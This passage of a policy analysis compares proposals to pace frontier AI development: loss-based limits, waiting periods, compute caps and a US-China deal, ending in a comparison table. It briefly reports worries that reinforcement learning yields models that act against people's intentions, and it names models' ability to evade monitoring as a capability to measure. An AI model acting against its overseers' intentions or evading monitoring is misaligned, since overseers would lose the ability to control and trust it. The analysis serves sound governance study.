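A limit based on loss misses other kinds of progress, as Anthropic's chief science officer argued on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports them in detail.

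Loss measures only pretraining, so it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149. A loss limit set between those two models would have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker one, and allowed o3.

A developer could also cheat with almost no effort, by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*,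 Lorica (2026) relays a related worry that companies would use the waiting time to look for better ways to train, which would build up an overhang behind the limit.

These objections rule out perplexity as the only measure. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last matters most for telling a high ceiling from a low one, because it would show directly whether self-improvement was accelerating or fading. By early December OpenAI and Anthropic had both published loss figures, but no companies had agreed on a limit.

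### A deal between countries

Only international designs gain much more than a year. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by AI Futures Project, describes an American-Chinese deal that delays superintelligence by ten years and makes all AI research public. This openness makes cheating easier to see and gives companies less reason to pay for advances that rivals can copy. Under the deal, engineers alter data centers so that the hardware can run models but not train them. Regulators then let development continue where the evidence of safety is good enough.

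If progress continues and the deal holds, it would provide ten years, far more than any other proposal from 2026 offers. If capabilities level off next year, the protection will have been unnecessary, but the two countries will have rebuilt their data centers and left them open to attack by each other, and their companies will have given up their trade secrets. The countries wouldn't find this out soon, because a slowdown under the deal would look much like a ceiling. The deal, which no government has adopted, would also be the hardest of these designs to lift safely, because hardware would accumulate while it lasted.

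### Comparing the designs

Companies and governments have adopted the designs that gain the least time. Of the rest, waiting periods hold up best under both assumptions, because they slow AI most when self-improvement is fast and have little effect once it stops. A 14-day wait is too short to matter much. A wait of several months, enforced by outside evaluators, could gain about as much time as the 15% cap and would be easier to justify to someone who expects a low ceiling. Neither would satisfy someone who thinks safety research needs decades. For that person, an international deal may be worth accepting despite the heavy burdens it would impose under a low ceiling.

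| Design | Time gained if the ceiling is high | Cost if the ceiling is low | Effect of better algorithms | Ease of lifting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | None directly | Paperwork | Misses dangerous models within a few years | Easy | Law in the EU and California |
| Rising threshold | None directly | Small, but may cover no models | Misses older dangers even sooner | Easy | Proposed; EU law requires updates |
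| Falling threshold | None directly | Reports from more and more developers | Keeps up if regulators estimate the rate correctly | Easy | Proposed |
| Pause triggered by tests | As long as the pause lasts, if the test works | Almost none, if today's models don't trigger it | More groups outside the tests reach the ability | Developers must show that safeguards work | Company promises, since weakened |
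| Limit on assessed risk | About a year for the US alone | Cost of assessors | Small, if assessors keep up | Adjustable | Proposed |
| Tools requested in the July letter | None until someone uses them | Cost of developing them | Depends on the tool | Nothing to lift | Requested |
| 14-day wait | At most 12 weeks over six generations | Almost none | No direct effect | Easy | Adopted by Anthropic |
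| 60- to 90-day wait | At most 1 to 1.5 years over six generations | Very small | No direct effect | Easy | Proposed by Amodei |
| Nine-month rule | About a year for the US alone | Small, and fades after a plateau | No direct effect | Fairly easy | Proposed by AI Futures Project |
| Cap and tax on research compute | Depends on the cap | Slower cost-cutting | Weakens the tax and adds to the overhang | Adjustable | Proposed by Calero |
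| 15% cap on capabilities research | About a year | Slower cost-cutting, but more compute for customers | Shortens the delay, as does growth in total compute | Adjustable, but risky to end suddenly | Proposed by Larsen and Dean; Anthropic publishes its allocation |
| Perplexity limits | Unknown; reinforcement learning gets around them | Almost none | Better pretraining reaches the limit sooner; other gains escape it | One step at a time | Proposed; OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures |
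| *AI 2040: Plan A* | About ten years, if the deal holds | High | Slower while the deal holds, but hardware builds up | Dangerous if the deal collapses | Proposed |
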